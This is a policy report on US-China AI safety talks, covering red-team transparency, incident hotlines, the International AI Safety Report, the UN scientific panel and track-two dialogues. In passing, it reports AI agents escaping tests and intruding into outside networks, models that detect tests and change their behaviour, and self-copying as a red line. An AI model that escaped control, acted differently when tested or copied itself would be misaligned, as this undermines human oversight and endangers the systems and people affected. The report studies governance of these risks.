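Suppose the United States and China want to compare how they check whether their AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Both countries face this danger, because a disease would not stop at a border and a terrorist could use a model from either country. If one country's developers tested their models only after release, the other country would have good reason to persuade them to test earlier, especially when people can download a model and its developer cannot recall it.

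Describing some parts of an AI test would help a rival more than describing others. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) suggests discussing how to organise red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave. Participants could compare who belongs to such a team, whether its members are independent of the developer, and how long they have to test a model before release. They could also compare what kind of result would delay a release, and how often developers should test again as they update a model and users discover new abilities.

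Singer would withhold specialist biological knowledge and details of how testers prompt a model to disclose sensitive information. Each side would probably also withhold any weaknesses in its safeguards and its test results for unreleased models, which would show how capable those models were. A list of the diseases that testers worry about most could reveal where a country thinks its defences are poor, so officials would do better to refer only to "high-risk biological agents".

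Rival states can discuss how to organise a red team within these limits, because explaining it gives a rival little help in building a weapon. The rival may also know much of it already. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the lab's results were similar to his company's.

These limits also make the exchange less useful. A country could describe excellent testing procedures while asking its models questions so easy that none ever failed. To check this, the other country would need to see some of the questions, which both want to keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues mention early versions of secure computing environments that can run a test without exposing its contents. Until such tools are reliable enough for rivals to trust, discussing procedures can spread good practices but cannot prove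 that either country follows them.

Singer wants the American government to prepare with the companies that build the models, because they know best which details would reveal intellectual property or security information. This is sensible, although a company may also call something a security secret because discussing it would be embarrassing or commercially awkward.

### Why export controls and censorship fail

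Export controls are a poor subject for such talks because relaxing them would directly help a rival. The usual proposal is "chips for safety", in which the United States would sell China more advanced chips in return for stricter Chinese safety measures. China could use the chips for any purpose, and the United States could not easily check whether China had kept its promise. Singer thinks the United States should reject any such deal.

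Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks where the two governments already discuss them. This would keep a trade dispute from taking over a discussion of biological weapons, but only if both sides agree to the separation. China has far more reason than the United States to raise the controls, so an agenda without them favours the American position. Either government can still stop the talks by insisting on a subject that fails the test.

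Censorship is a poor subject for talks between China and the United States because the two governments do not agree that they share a danger. Guest and Williams point out that China requires generative AI systems to uphold "core socialist values", while few Americans would regard a breach of that rule as misuse. Discussing how to prevent misuse could even do harm, because a filter that recognises requests for help with a weapon works in much the same way as one that recognises criticism of a government. Engineers who improved the first might also improve the second. Kimmel thinks the two countries will never agree on censorship and that the United States should respond with its own measures.

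Some analysts want to avoid bargaining altogether. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic but vital. As Brookings explains the idea, each country would do what it thought necessary and discuss what it had learned, without making its own tests or restraint conditional on a concession from the other.

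Parallel action works well for subjects such as testing procedures, because neither side has to check that the other has kept a bargain. It is less suitable for measures that require a large sacrifice, such as delaying a model, so it will probably cover only precautions that each country already finds acceptable.

### Words that mean different things to each side

Even a subject that passes the test can produce an empty agreement if the two sides mean different things by the same words. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American engineer might take this to mean AI that protects its users and that people can stop. Kimmel warns that such words may also refer to protecting a country's technology industry and national security against foreign threats. In that sense, a "controllable" system might be one that no foreign supplier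 can cut off.

A "controllable" model can reasonably mean one that is free of foreign control or one that humans can control. The American government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 gave many countries a practical reason to care about the first, and the year's escaped agents gave them a reason to care about the second. But if the United States and China both promised to make their models controllable, the United States might expect a reliable way to shut down a dangerous agent while China pointed to its use of Chinese chips, and each could sincerely claim to have kept the promise.

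Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), who have held unofficial talks since 2019, noticed early that a lack of shared definitions limited how precisely each team could understand the other's views (Brookings, 2025). They therefore wrote parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese. Brookings reports that when they discussed their first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published rather than trying to agree on a vague common definition.

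The teams later moved on to the risks of AI. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Comparing definitions passes the test easily, since published definitions contain no secrets and a misunderstanding could be dangerous for both sides.

A glossary cannot help much when governments prefer to be vague, as the G20's members did about fairness in 2019. If negotiators had to specify whether "controllable" meant control by the user, the developer or the state, they might agree on less.

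### Where the four studies agree

The studies are not fully independent. Siddiqui also co-led the paper by Bucknall and colleagues and commented on the brief by Guest and Williams, and Kimmel took some of the topics in his poll from the report by Siddiqui and colleagues. The studies also covered different questions, so a subject missing from one was not necessarily rejected. The table includes Kimmel's own advice as well as his poll results.

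| Subject | Guest and Williams | Bucknall and colleagues | Siddiqui and colleagues | Kimmel | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How developers organise safety tests | Lower risk | Minimal risk as a shared protocol | Recommended, through technical standards | Not a leading topic | Three in favour |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Procedures safe, technical methods sensitive | Moderate risk of exposing secrets | Tests for dangerous capabilities recommended for official talks | Weapons misuse a leading topic | All four leave room for it, but differ over methods |
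| Keeping dangerous AI from non-state actors | Lower risk if defences stay secret | Covers only standards for protecting model weights | Recommended for official talks | A leading topic | Three in favour, one in part |
| Verification methods | Not assessed | Minimal to moderate risk | Not a main recommendation | Not a leading topic | One in favour |
| AI and nuclear weapons | Not assessed | Cited as a precedent | Cited as a precedent | A leading topic, above 50% feasibility among former officials | One in favour, two cite a precedent |
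| Repairing open-source software | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not a main recommendation | Above 50% feasibility among former officials | One in favour |
| Export controls | Left out of scope | Not assessed | Sensitive subjects set aside | Leave to economic talks | None in favour |
| Censorship | Warn that views of misuse differ | Not assessed | Sensitive subjects set aside | No agreement possible | None in favour |

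## What official talks between the United States and China have achieved

American and Chinese officials have publicly acknowledged two exchanges on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have announced more, and the table separates those announcements from what the two governments had visibly done by the last week of November 2026.

| Occasion | What the governments announced | What they had visibly done |
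|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Interest in further talks on AI risk | Held one meeting, with no second under Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Made the statement, without any means of checking it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Discussed AI during trade talks in New York in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents | Discussed AI when the presidents met in Shenzhen |
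| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI (the American account) | Published no text |

### The Geneva meeting and the nuclear statement

The Geneva meeting followed from a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in late 2023. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans afterwards called the discussions "candid and constructive", the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both signalled that they wanted to continue.

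Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander are less positive in a July 2026 commentary for Brookings. They say the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. They write that the meeting was meant to focus on military uses of AI but drifted into politics and trade. This is an American account, and a Chinese participant might reply that trade restrictions were the part of AI policy that most needed discussing.

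*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, instead attributes the lapse to Donald Trump's return to office, after which the second round never reached the agenda. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged Trump's transition team to resume the dialogue and found that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". Both explanations are probably right. Biden's officials had eight months after Geneva to hold another meeting and did not, so the change of government can't be the whole reason.

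In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on one thing, the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Each government thought the restraint sensible for its own reasons, and the negotiators settled only when and where to announce it.

The statement added little to US commitments, because the United States had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022. China had not joined that promise, so its agreement was new. But the wording covers only the final decision. An officer who has a few minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles still makes that decision, but may have little real control over it.

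### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

The Trump administration became interested in talks in the spring of 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model to the public. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, the model alarmed both governments, and officials quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI before Trump visited Beijing in May.

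The two presidents agreed there to open a dialogue, but their governments disclosed it piecemeal. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump said the leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, four days after Trump's visit ended. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but does not mention AI, which may mean that officials had agreed to little more than talking.

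People on each side took the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. According to Fudan University, Bessent believed that the Americans could discuss AI because "we are in the lead", and that China wanted to talk about guardrails for the same reason. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world", which is unlikely to have reassured Chinese experts who worry about having to accept American rules.

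Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that the first AI talks under Trump would take place in September, before Xi visited Washington. These were probably the talks in New York on 20 September, when Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) describes the meeting as a consultation on economics and trade, and mentions the dialogues on AI in a single sentence. Officials responsible for tariffs therefore conducted the first known exchange on AI in more than two years.

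The White House published the results of the Washington summit on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, summarises them as a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, which the White House said both sides had agreed to use.

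China's foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments agreed that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and that another exchange would follow in November, but they differed over its main purpose. Bessent later said he expected to discuss checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which China had listed. Three days after the summit, a Chinese comment called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

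Whether the November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. News reports of the meeting describe no separate session of the dialogue, although officials may have held one without announcing it.

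Bessent announced the main result in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

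The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a less specific account than Bessent's, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints both. According to Xinhua, Xi said the countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". His published words don't mention weapons, though he may well have agreed to more in private.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the nuclear statement did, but it has a large gap. Bessent said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and an army could argue that a drone attacking a single vehicle is not a major action. In the same week, American delegates in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. These positions are compatible, since the administration seems willing to state a principle as long as it doesn't become a binding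 rule.

### The sceptics' case

Jay Kimmel, the former diplomat, favours a dialogue but gives good reasons to doubt it. He reports the view that China has an incentive to concede very little, because a long negotiation delays change and China often prefers things as they are. He adds that both governments may want to talk without acting, because a dialogue gives leaders good news to announce after a tense summit, makes them look responsible, and can hold off binding rules. In 2026 the two presidents announced much the same dialogue in May and again in September, which fits this suspicion fairly well.

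Past promises give the sceptics more evidence. In their 2015 agreement on hacking, the two governments said they would not "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets for their companies' benefit. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. An accused government could reply that it had wanted a stolen aircraft design for its air force, or that it had known nothing about the hackers. A promise about AI could fail in the same way. If it forbade only deliberate attacks by AI agents, for example, the country responsible could always claim that an attack was an accident.

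Disputes over unrelated issues can also end talks, and a dialogue on AI would be just as exposed to them. China suspended dialogues with the United States, including the talks on climate change, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. According to Kimmel, contacts also shrank after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and after a Chinese jet collided with an American surveillance plane.

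The most worrying precedent for an AI incident channel comes from 2023, during the dispute over what the United States called a Chinese spy balloon. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel thinks a hotline could go unused in the same way if an AI incident were politically sensitive.

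These failures are a strong reason not to rely on a dialogue to restrain either government, but a weaker reason not to hold one. The stalling argument holds only if the talks delay something useful that a government would otherwise have done. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Trump told the regional summit there that he opposed "globalist regulation" of the technology, a position he has taken whether or not there were talks with China.

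There is some evidence, however, that the talks have delayed action against Chinese firms. The administration held back its blacklist of these firms to protect relations with Beijing. It was also protecting trade, so the AI talks were only part of the reason. But a sceptic can fairly say that each new summit gives officials another reason to wait.

### The case for a narrow exchange

Those who want talks reply that a narrow exchange requires little of either side and could prevent one government from misreading an incident. For example, an AI agent might escape from a test in California and enter the control system of a Chinese power company. The Chinese engineers would see an intruder working through American servers and have little time to decide whether a company had made a mistake or the American government had begun an attack. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety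 Despite Mutual Distrust*, fears that an accident of this kind could provoke retaliation when governments distrust each other.

The danger would be greater if the agent reached a network that also served military or nuclear commanders. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that the 2022 American review of nuclear policy suggested that the country might use nuclear weapons after some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which she thinks might include cyberattacks. A message saying that a company had lost control of its agent would give Chinese officials a reason to wait before responding to the shutdown of the power station.

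A government could also lie and call a real attack an accident. The message would therefore be most useful if it included facts the other side could check, such as the addresses the agent was using and when the company would shut it down.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose starting with regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies, a more modest step than a hotline. The experts would exchange methods but not negotiate over them. They would first discuss AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that helps with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure, for example by writing defective code. Senior officials would also attend, to avoid repeating the mismatch between the delegations in Geneva.

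They would leave out export controls and Chinese access to American models. They also advise the United States not to press China to stop releasing models that anyone can download, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies. But experts from both countries could work on making such models safer, which neither country knows how to do reliably.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, had suggested that the two governments create a crisis mechanism and agree on red lines for cyberattacks and other dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later the presidents announced an incident channel, so on that point they promised more than the two sympathetic analysts had expected. But holding the September exchange during trade talks made it harder to separate AI safety from economic disputes.

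Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, agrees with much of the American proposal. She would also begin with misuse by non-state actors, and would like a joint technical group to meet regularly. But she thinks the main obstacles are political. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a meeting. She criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared dangers while increasingly treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. She also criticises Beijing because, as of September, it had not published a clear agenda of its own, which left the Americans to shape the discussion.

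The Fudan researchers go further on trade, and call chips the easiest test to verify of both sides' sincerity in the dialogue. This is a problem for the plan to leave export controls out, because even if American negotiators keep chips off the agenda, Chinese negotiators may still judge the talks by what Washington does about chips.

### What an incident notice would need

On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that no public document specified who would staff the channel, exactly what it was for, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Two days later, Veja wrote in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* that it expected the governments to settle the details in the coming days. They may have settled some privately, but publicly they have only agreed to create the channel.

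The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. They provide a secure 24-hour line for short, standardised messages about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed sees merit in the model but points out a serious difference. A government knows what its own nuclear forces are doing, whereas a private company will usually be the first to know that its AI agent has escaped.

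Before Washington can send any notice, a company has to detect the problem and report it. American rules leave much of this to the company, and some of the year's intrusions came to light only because developers reported themselves. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel modeled on the nuclear one is pointless without regulation of AI companies. That is probably too strong, since even a late warning could prevent a misunderstanding. But the American government can't promise a prompt warning if it depends on a company to volunteer the information.

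The two governments then need a shared definition of an incident. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that, before the September summit, officials considered warnings about rogue AI detected anywhere in the world and about autonomous systems whose actions might look like an attack. A harmless malfunction near a military base might call for only the second kind of warning. Neither government has published a definition. The American name for the channel doesn't help, because an official who took "super intelligence" literally could say that no such incident had ever occurred.

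Even with a definition, officials would have to know how serious an incident must be before they report it, and no threshold is public. The case of the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health-statistics service shows why setting one is hard. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, so a rule based on proven harm would not require a report, though a rule based on unauthorised access would. If the threshold were very low, a serious warning might arrive among hundreds of trivial ones.

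The message must also reach somebody with the authority to act. Whoever receives it needs to know which minister to contact at any hour, and someone in the sending country must be able to make the company stop its agent. Xiao notes that companies and universities have most of the expertise, but governments have the authority. She suggests naming contact points in the relevant agencies first and developing them into a crisis system later. Neither country has publicly named any. Bessent, the treasury secretary, has done most of the talking for the American side, but other officials would have to staff an emergency line.

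Finally, both governments need a reason to use the channel. A government whose company has lost control of an agent has good reason to send a warning, because it will want to avoid retaliation. It may still hesitate if the message would embarrass the company or reveal what an unreleased model can do. The recipient has good reason to answer, since it could learn how to block the agent. But in a political crisis, a government may prefer to show its anger by staying silent.

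Both governments certainly have an interest in avoiding an accidental conflict, but neither has announced any duty to reply to the other. Regular contact might help. The nuclear centres handle routine treaty notifications, so their staff communicate even when there is no emergency. American and Chinese officials could likewise exchange test messages and reports of minor software weaknesses, which would at least show them, before anything urgent came up, whether the other side was answering.

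## Can scientists and unofficial meetings keep politics out?

The official US-China dialogue on AI lapsed for more than two years after its May 2024 meeting, but scientists and former officials from the two countries kept meeting. Some observers think they can succeed where diplomats fail. According to Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), government-led efforts cannot avoid becoming politicised even when the governments share a goal, whereas scientists have shown that they can take the politics out of safety discussions.

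At its most modest, this claim is that scientists can agree with foreign colleagues even when their governments are rivals. A more ambitious version adds that the governments will then accept the scientists' findings instead of fighting over them.

### Why scientists might do better than diplomats

Chatham House says that scientists start from evidence and are used to admitting uncertainty and having others check their work, while political leaders are under more pressure to sound certain. Revising an estimate after a new experiment is part of a researcher's job, but a minister who has promised that a technology is safe will find it embarrassing to change her mind. The institute's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments regular summaries of climate research.

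Unofficial talks also let participants explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability", as David Edelman, a former American official who has spent seven years in such talks with Chinese experts, explained in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026). The governments can later take up some of the ideas or none. If a retired general suggests a limit on AI in missile-warning systems, for example, his government can learn how the other side reacts without having offered anything. Repeated contact should help too, because people who have met for years can better judge what a colleague means.

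Chatham House also admits that scientists have political biases, that states have pursued their interests in technical standards, and that politicians can "co-opt, re-frame or even blame" experts. It claims only that science makes the discussion less political, which is easier to defend than the claim that science keeps politics out altogether.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023 and asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes its purpose as a shared, science-based understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The report summarises published research on what the most advanced systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well safeguards work. Its writers presented an interim version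 in Seoul in May 2024, a full one before the Paris summit and a second edition in February 2026.

Governments influence the *International AI Safety Report* through an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its members (Bengio, 2025). China chose Zeng Yi, the researcher who had warned the Security Council about human extinction. Some other members, including Canada's chief science adviser and France's national coordinator for AI, worked for their governments.

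The panel of government representatives cannot veto the report's text. When Ireland's representative thought the interim version "excessively negative", Bengio, as chair, could publish the objection and keep the text. The IPCC's summaries for policymakers, by contrast, need line-by-line approval from representatives of 195 governments, and critics say this process produces overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. But the scientists are less protected from the British government than from most others, because it wrote the rules that gave Bengio editorial control without negotiating them with anyone else, and the report's secretariat works inside its AI Security Institute.

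The United States did not continue to back the report. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim update, still counted 30 countries on the panel. Three months later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) named 29, without the United States. Bengio said that the Americans had commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department, which had appeared in the 2025 edition, did not explain why. The administration may have objected to the content or simply to another international commitment.

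It was hardly a commitment, however, since panel members give only technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorse any policy. Later the same month, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which was also non-binding. One difference is that the declaration contained very little about danger. The scientists reported that companies had released models with stronger safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, and that some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. An administration that opposes regulation has more to fear from findings like these than from a vague call for trustworthy AI, though this is only a guess at its reasons.

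Even governments that welcomed the report used it to argue for what they already wanted. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, quotes two ministers who did this without misusing the science. Britain's minister for AI said trust was crucial to better public services and new jobs. India's technology minister said safety in the global South was closely tied to inclusion, and asked for fair access to computing power and data.

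### The UN's scientific panel

UN members disagreed about how independent the UN's scientific panel should be. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to involve governments deeply. They argued that governments are more likely to act on findings they helped write, even if the work becomes slower and less independent. A separate group of scientists could produce a faster annual assessment of the most advanced systems. They warned that a purely scientific process inside the UN could weaken the discussion of AI risks without winning political support.

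The UN chose something in between. The secretary-general proposed 40 experts and the General Assembly appointed them, despite American opposition, but they serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa lead the group. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and will publish a full one in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

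The experts described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. According to Tanner and colleagues, the experts found that the length of software task AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. They also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. They treated the gap between rich and poor countries as a gap in both access to AI and influence over how it develops.

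Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. This precaution is sensible because if the panel recommended a tax on data centres, for example, governments that opposed the tax would have a reason to attack the panel's figures on electricity use.

But experts also make political choices when they decide what to emphasise. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the panel for giving more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to inequality and the harms of existing systems, without explaining how it ranked them. The paper notes that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Calling existing rules inadequate also comes close to recommending new ones,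 and the paper says the panel dwelt on the rules' weaknesses instead of building on laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act.

Less than three months after the panel declined to recommend policies, its co-chair, Bengio, asked the Security Council for better reporting of AI incidents. He was entitled to give his opinion, but a government that disliked it might reasonably wonder whether he was neutral.

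Tucker and colleagues complain mainly that nobody outside the panel can check its independence. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but does not say how much they gave or on what conditions. It has not published its members' financial interests, and its secretariat belongs to a UN office with its own policy aims. The panel criticises companies for assessing their own products, yet relies heavily on evidence from those companies. Its mandate includes recording disagreements, but it presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point".

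Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this shows that anyone has captured the panel. They want it to explain how it reaches conclusions, publish records of its discussions and present competing views where members disagree. They also propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and a common fund so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism comes from someone who wanted it to exist. Most of these changes would take few resources, and the panel could adopt several before its full report.

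### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore's government invited scientists to agree on which problems in AI safety most need research. The resulting Singapore Consensus had 88 signatories from 11 countries, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay in China Focus by the recent graduate Yaqi Li. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and in July Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published a new version with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

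The contributors would be hard to bring together at an official meeting. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes took part, as did researchers from an institute with direct ties to the Chinese government. No contributor represents an American government agency.

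In 2025 the participants sorted the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. A year later they added society's ability to withstand failures, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. This research includes faster repair of vulnerable software and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also wanted tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and better safeguards for models that anyone can download. In a companion report they set out ten principles for AI agents, including that an agent should have no more access than it needs and that people should be able to interrupt it.

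The participants could agree on so much partly because a list of research priorities demands little of anyone. Bengio and colleagues write that such an agenda serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost", and describe it as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. But they also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Scientists from different countries therefore agreed that the remaining problem was partly political.

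The three bodies' similar conclusions are weaker evidence than they look, because Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. At the Brookings dialogue of July 2026, participants noticed that different forums were starting to describe AI risks in similar ways, and partly credited the Safety Report and the UN panel. A government that distrusts one of the three bodies may not be reassured that the other two agree with it.

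### Two long-running dialogues

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019. China Daily reported 11 meetings by January 2025, and *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 by June 2026. The two sides met in third countries, and by video during the pandemic. Besides the glossaries, each side has published reports on its research.

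Edelman says that "mutual interest" kept the talks going and that the governments did not trust each other. Both sides feared that terrorists might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that the two countries might end up in a war neither wanted. Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation, emphasises that the same people kept coming under two presidents. Li adds that private foundations paid for the meetings, so neither government could end them by cutting a budget.

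Ryan Hass, another American participant, calls the progress "jagged". Several meetings would seem to achieve nothing, and then one would achieve a good deal. This is believable, but until the next good meeting, a dialogue that was making no progress would look the same.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, began them in England in October 2023 and has since held meetings in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has also taken part, and he and Yao both sit on the Singapore steering committee.

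In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* calls the agreement reached in Venice later that year the group's most substantive so far, though Noema's publisher hosted that meeting, so the praise is not entirely impartial. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

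These scientists have named specific dangers that governments left out of the Paris and New Delhi texts. They could do so because nobody had to carry out the statements they signed. A professor who endorses a ban on self-copying AI does not have to decide how inspectors would detect such systems or what should happen to a company that allowed them.

Li's essay also mentions twelve rounds of talks, all of them part of a single channel between China and the West, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Tsinghua and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue also held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). In August 2026 Chinese officials and scholars met Americans in Beijing for a semi-official dialogue with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

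### What reached the governments

The official agenda of 2026 resembles the unofficial one. The experts had worried about terrorists using AI, and in May Scott Bessent said the two governments would work to keep powerful models away from terrorists. But Anthropic had announced Mythos the month before, and that alone could have put the subject on the agenda.

The official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 is evidence against the idea that unofficial talks prepare the way for governments. By then the Brookings and Tsinghua experts had been meeting for four and a half years. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that Americans and Chinese with close government ties were holding another unofficial exchange in Thailand at about the same time. Yet Hass calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and says the two governments arrived with different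 expectations of the agenda. Experts can't make officials prepare, but if their advice had been reaching the right people, a shared agenda would have been easy to agree on.

According to Li, this is because the Americans who attend these dialogues rarely mix with those who advise Congress on competition with China. He notes that there is no procedure for passing the glossary's definitions to the American standards institute. Ideas have spread more easily when people changed jobs. Jade Leung, for example, went from researching AI governance at Oxford to being chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute.

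The Safety Report's influence is clearer and can be seen in law. Participants in the Brookings dialogue said that Chinese AI law contains the report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) and that these now guide work on tracking AI's harms. California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on the report, according to Tanner and colleagues. The resemblance to Chinese law may be partly a coincidence, since the categories are fairly obvious. But California's lawmakers found the report useful even though the federal government later declined to back it, so a scientific assessment can influence policy without every government's backing.

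### Who can attend and speak freely

Chinese experts may be less free than American experts to disagree with their own government. In *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), a guide for organisers of such meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide expected the Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average and thought this might limit what they could say. Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons. Guest et al. nevertheless credit international networks of experts with helping nuclear arms control. Scientists who cannot criticise their government in public can still explain its worries to foreigners and report the foreigners' worries back home.

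Americans have different reasons to stay away. Guest and colleagues warn that their careers could suffer if people at home accuse them of dealing with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. Employers may also stop staff from going, for fear that they will reveal technical secrets. The people who know most about unreleased models are therefore the least likely to attend. Officials may be scarce too. Uma Kalkar, who helps organise unofficial meetings on AI safety, told Axios (2025) that Americans did come to them, but that there was "not necessarily always government presence". She denied that the United States was ignoring the subject.

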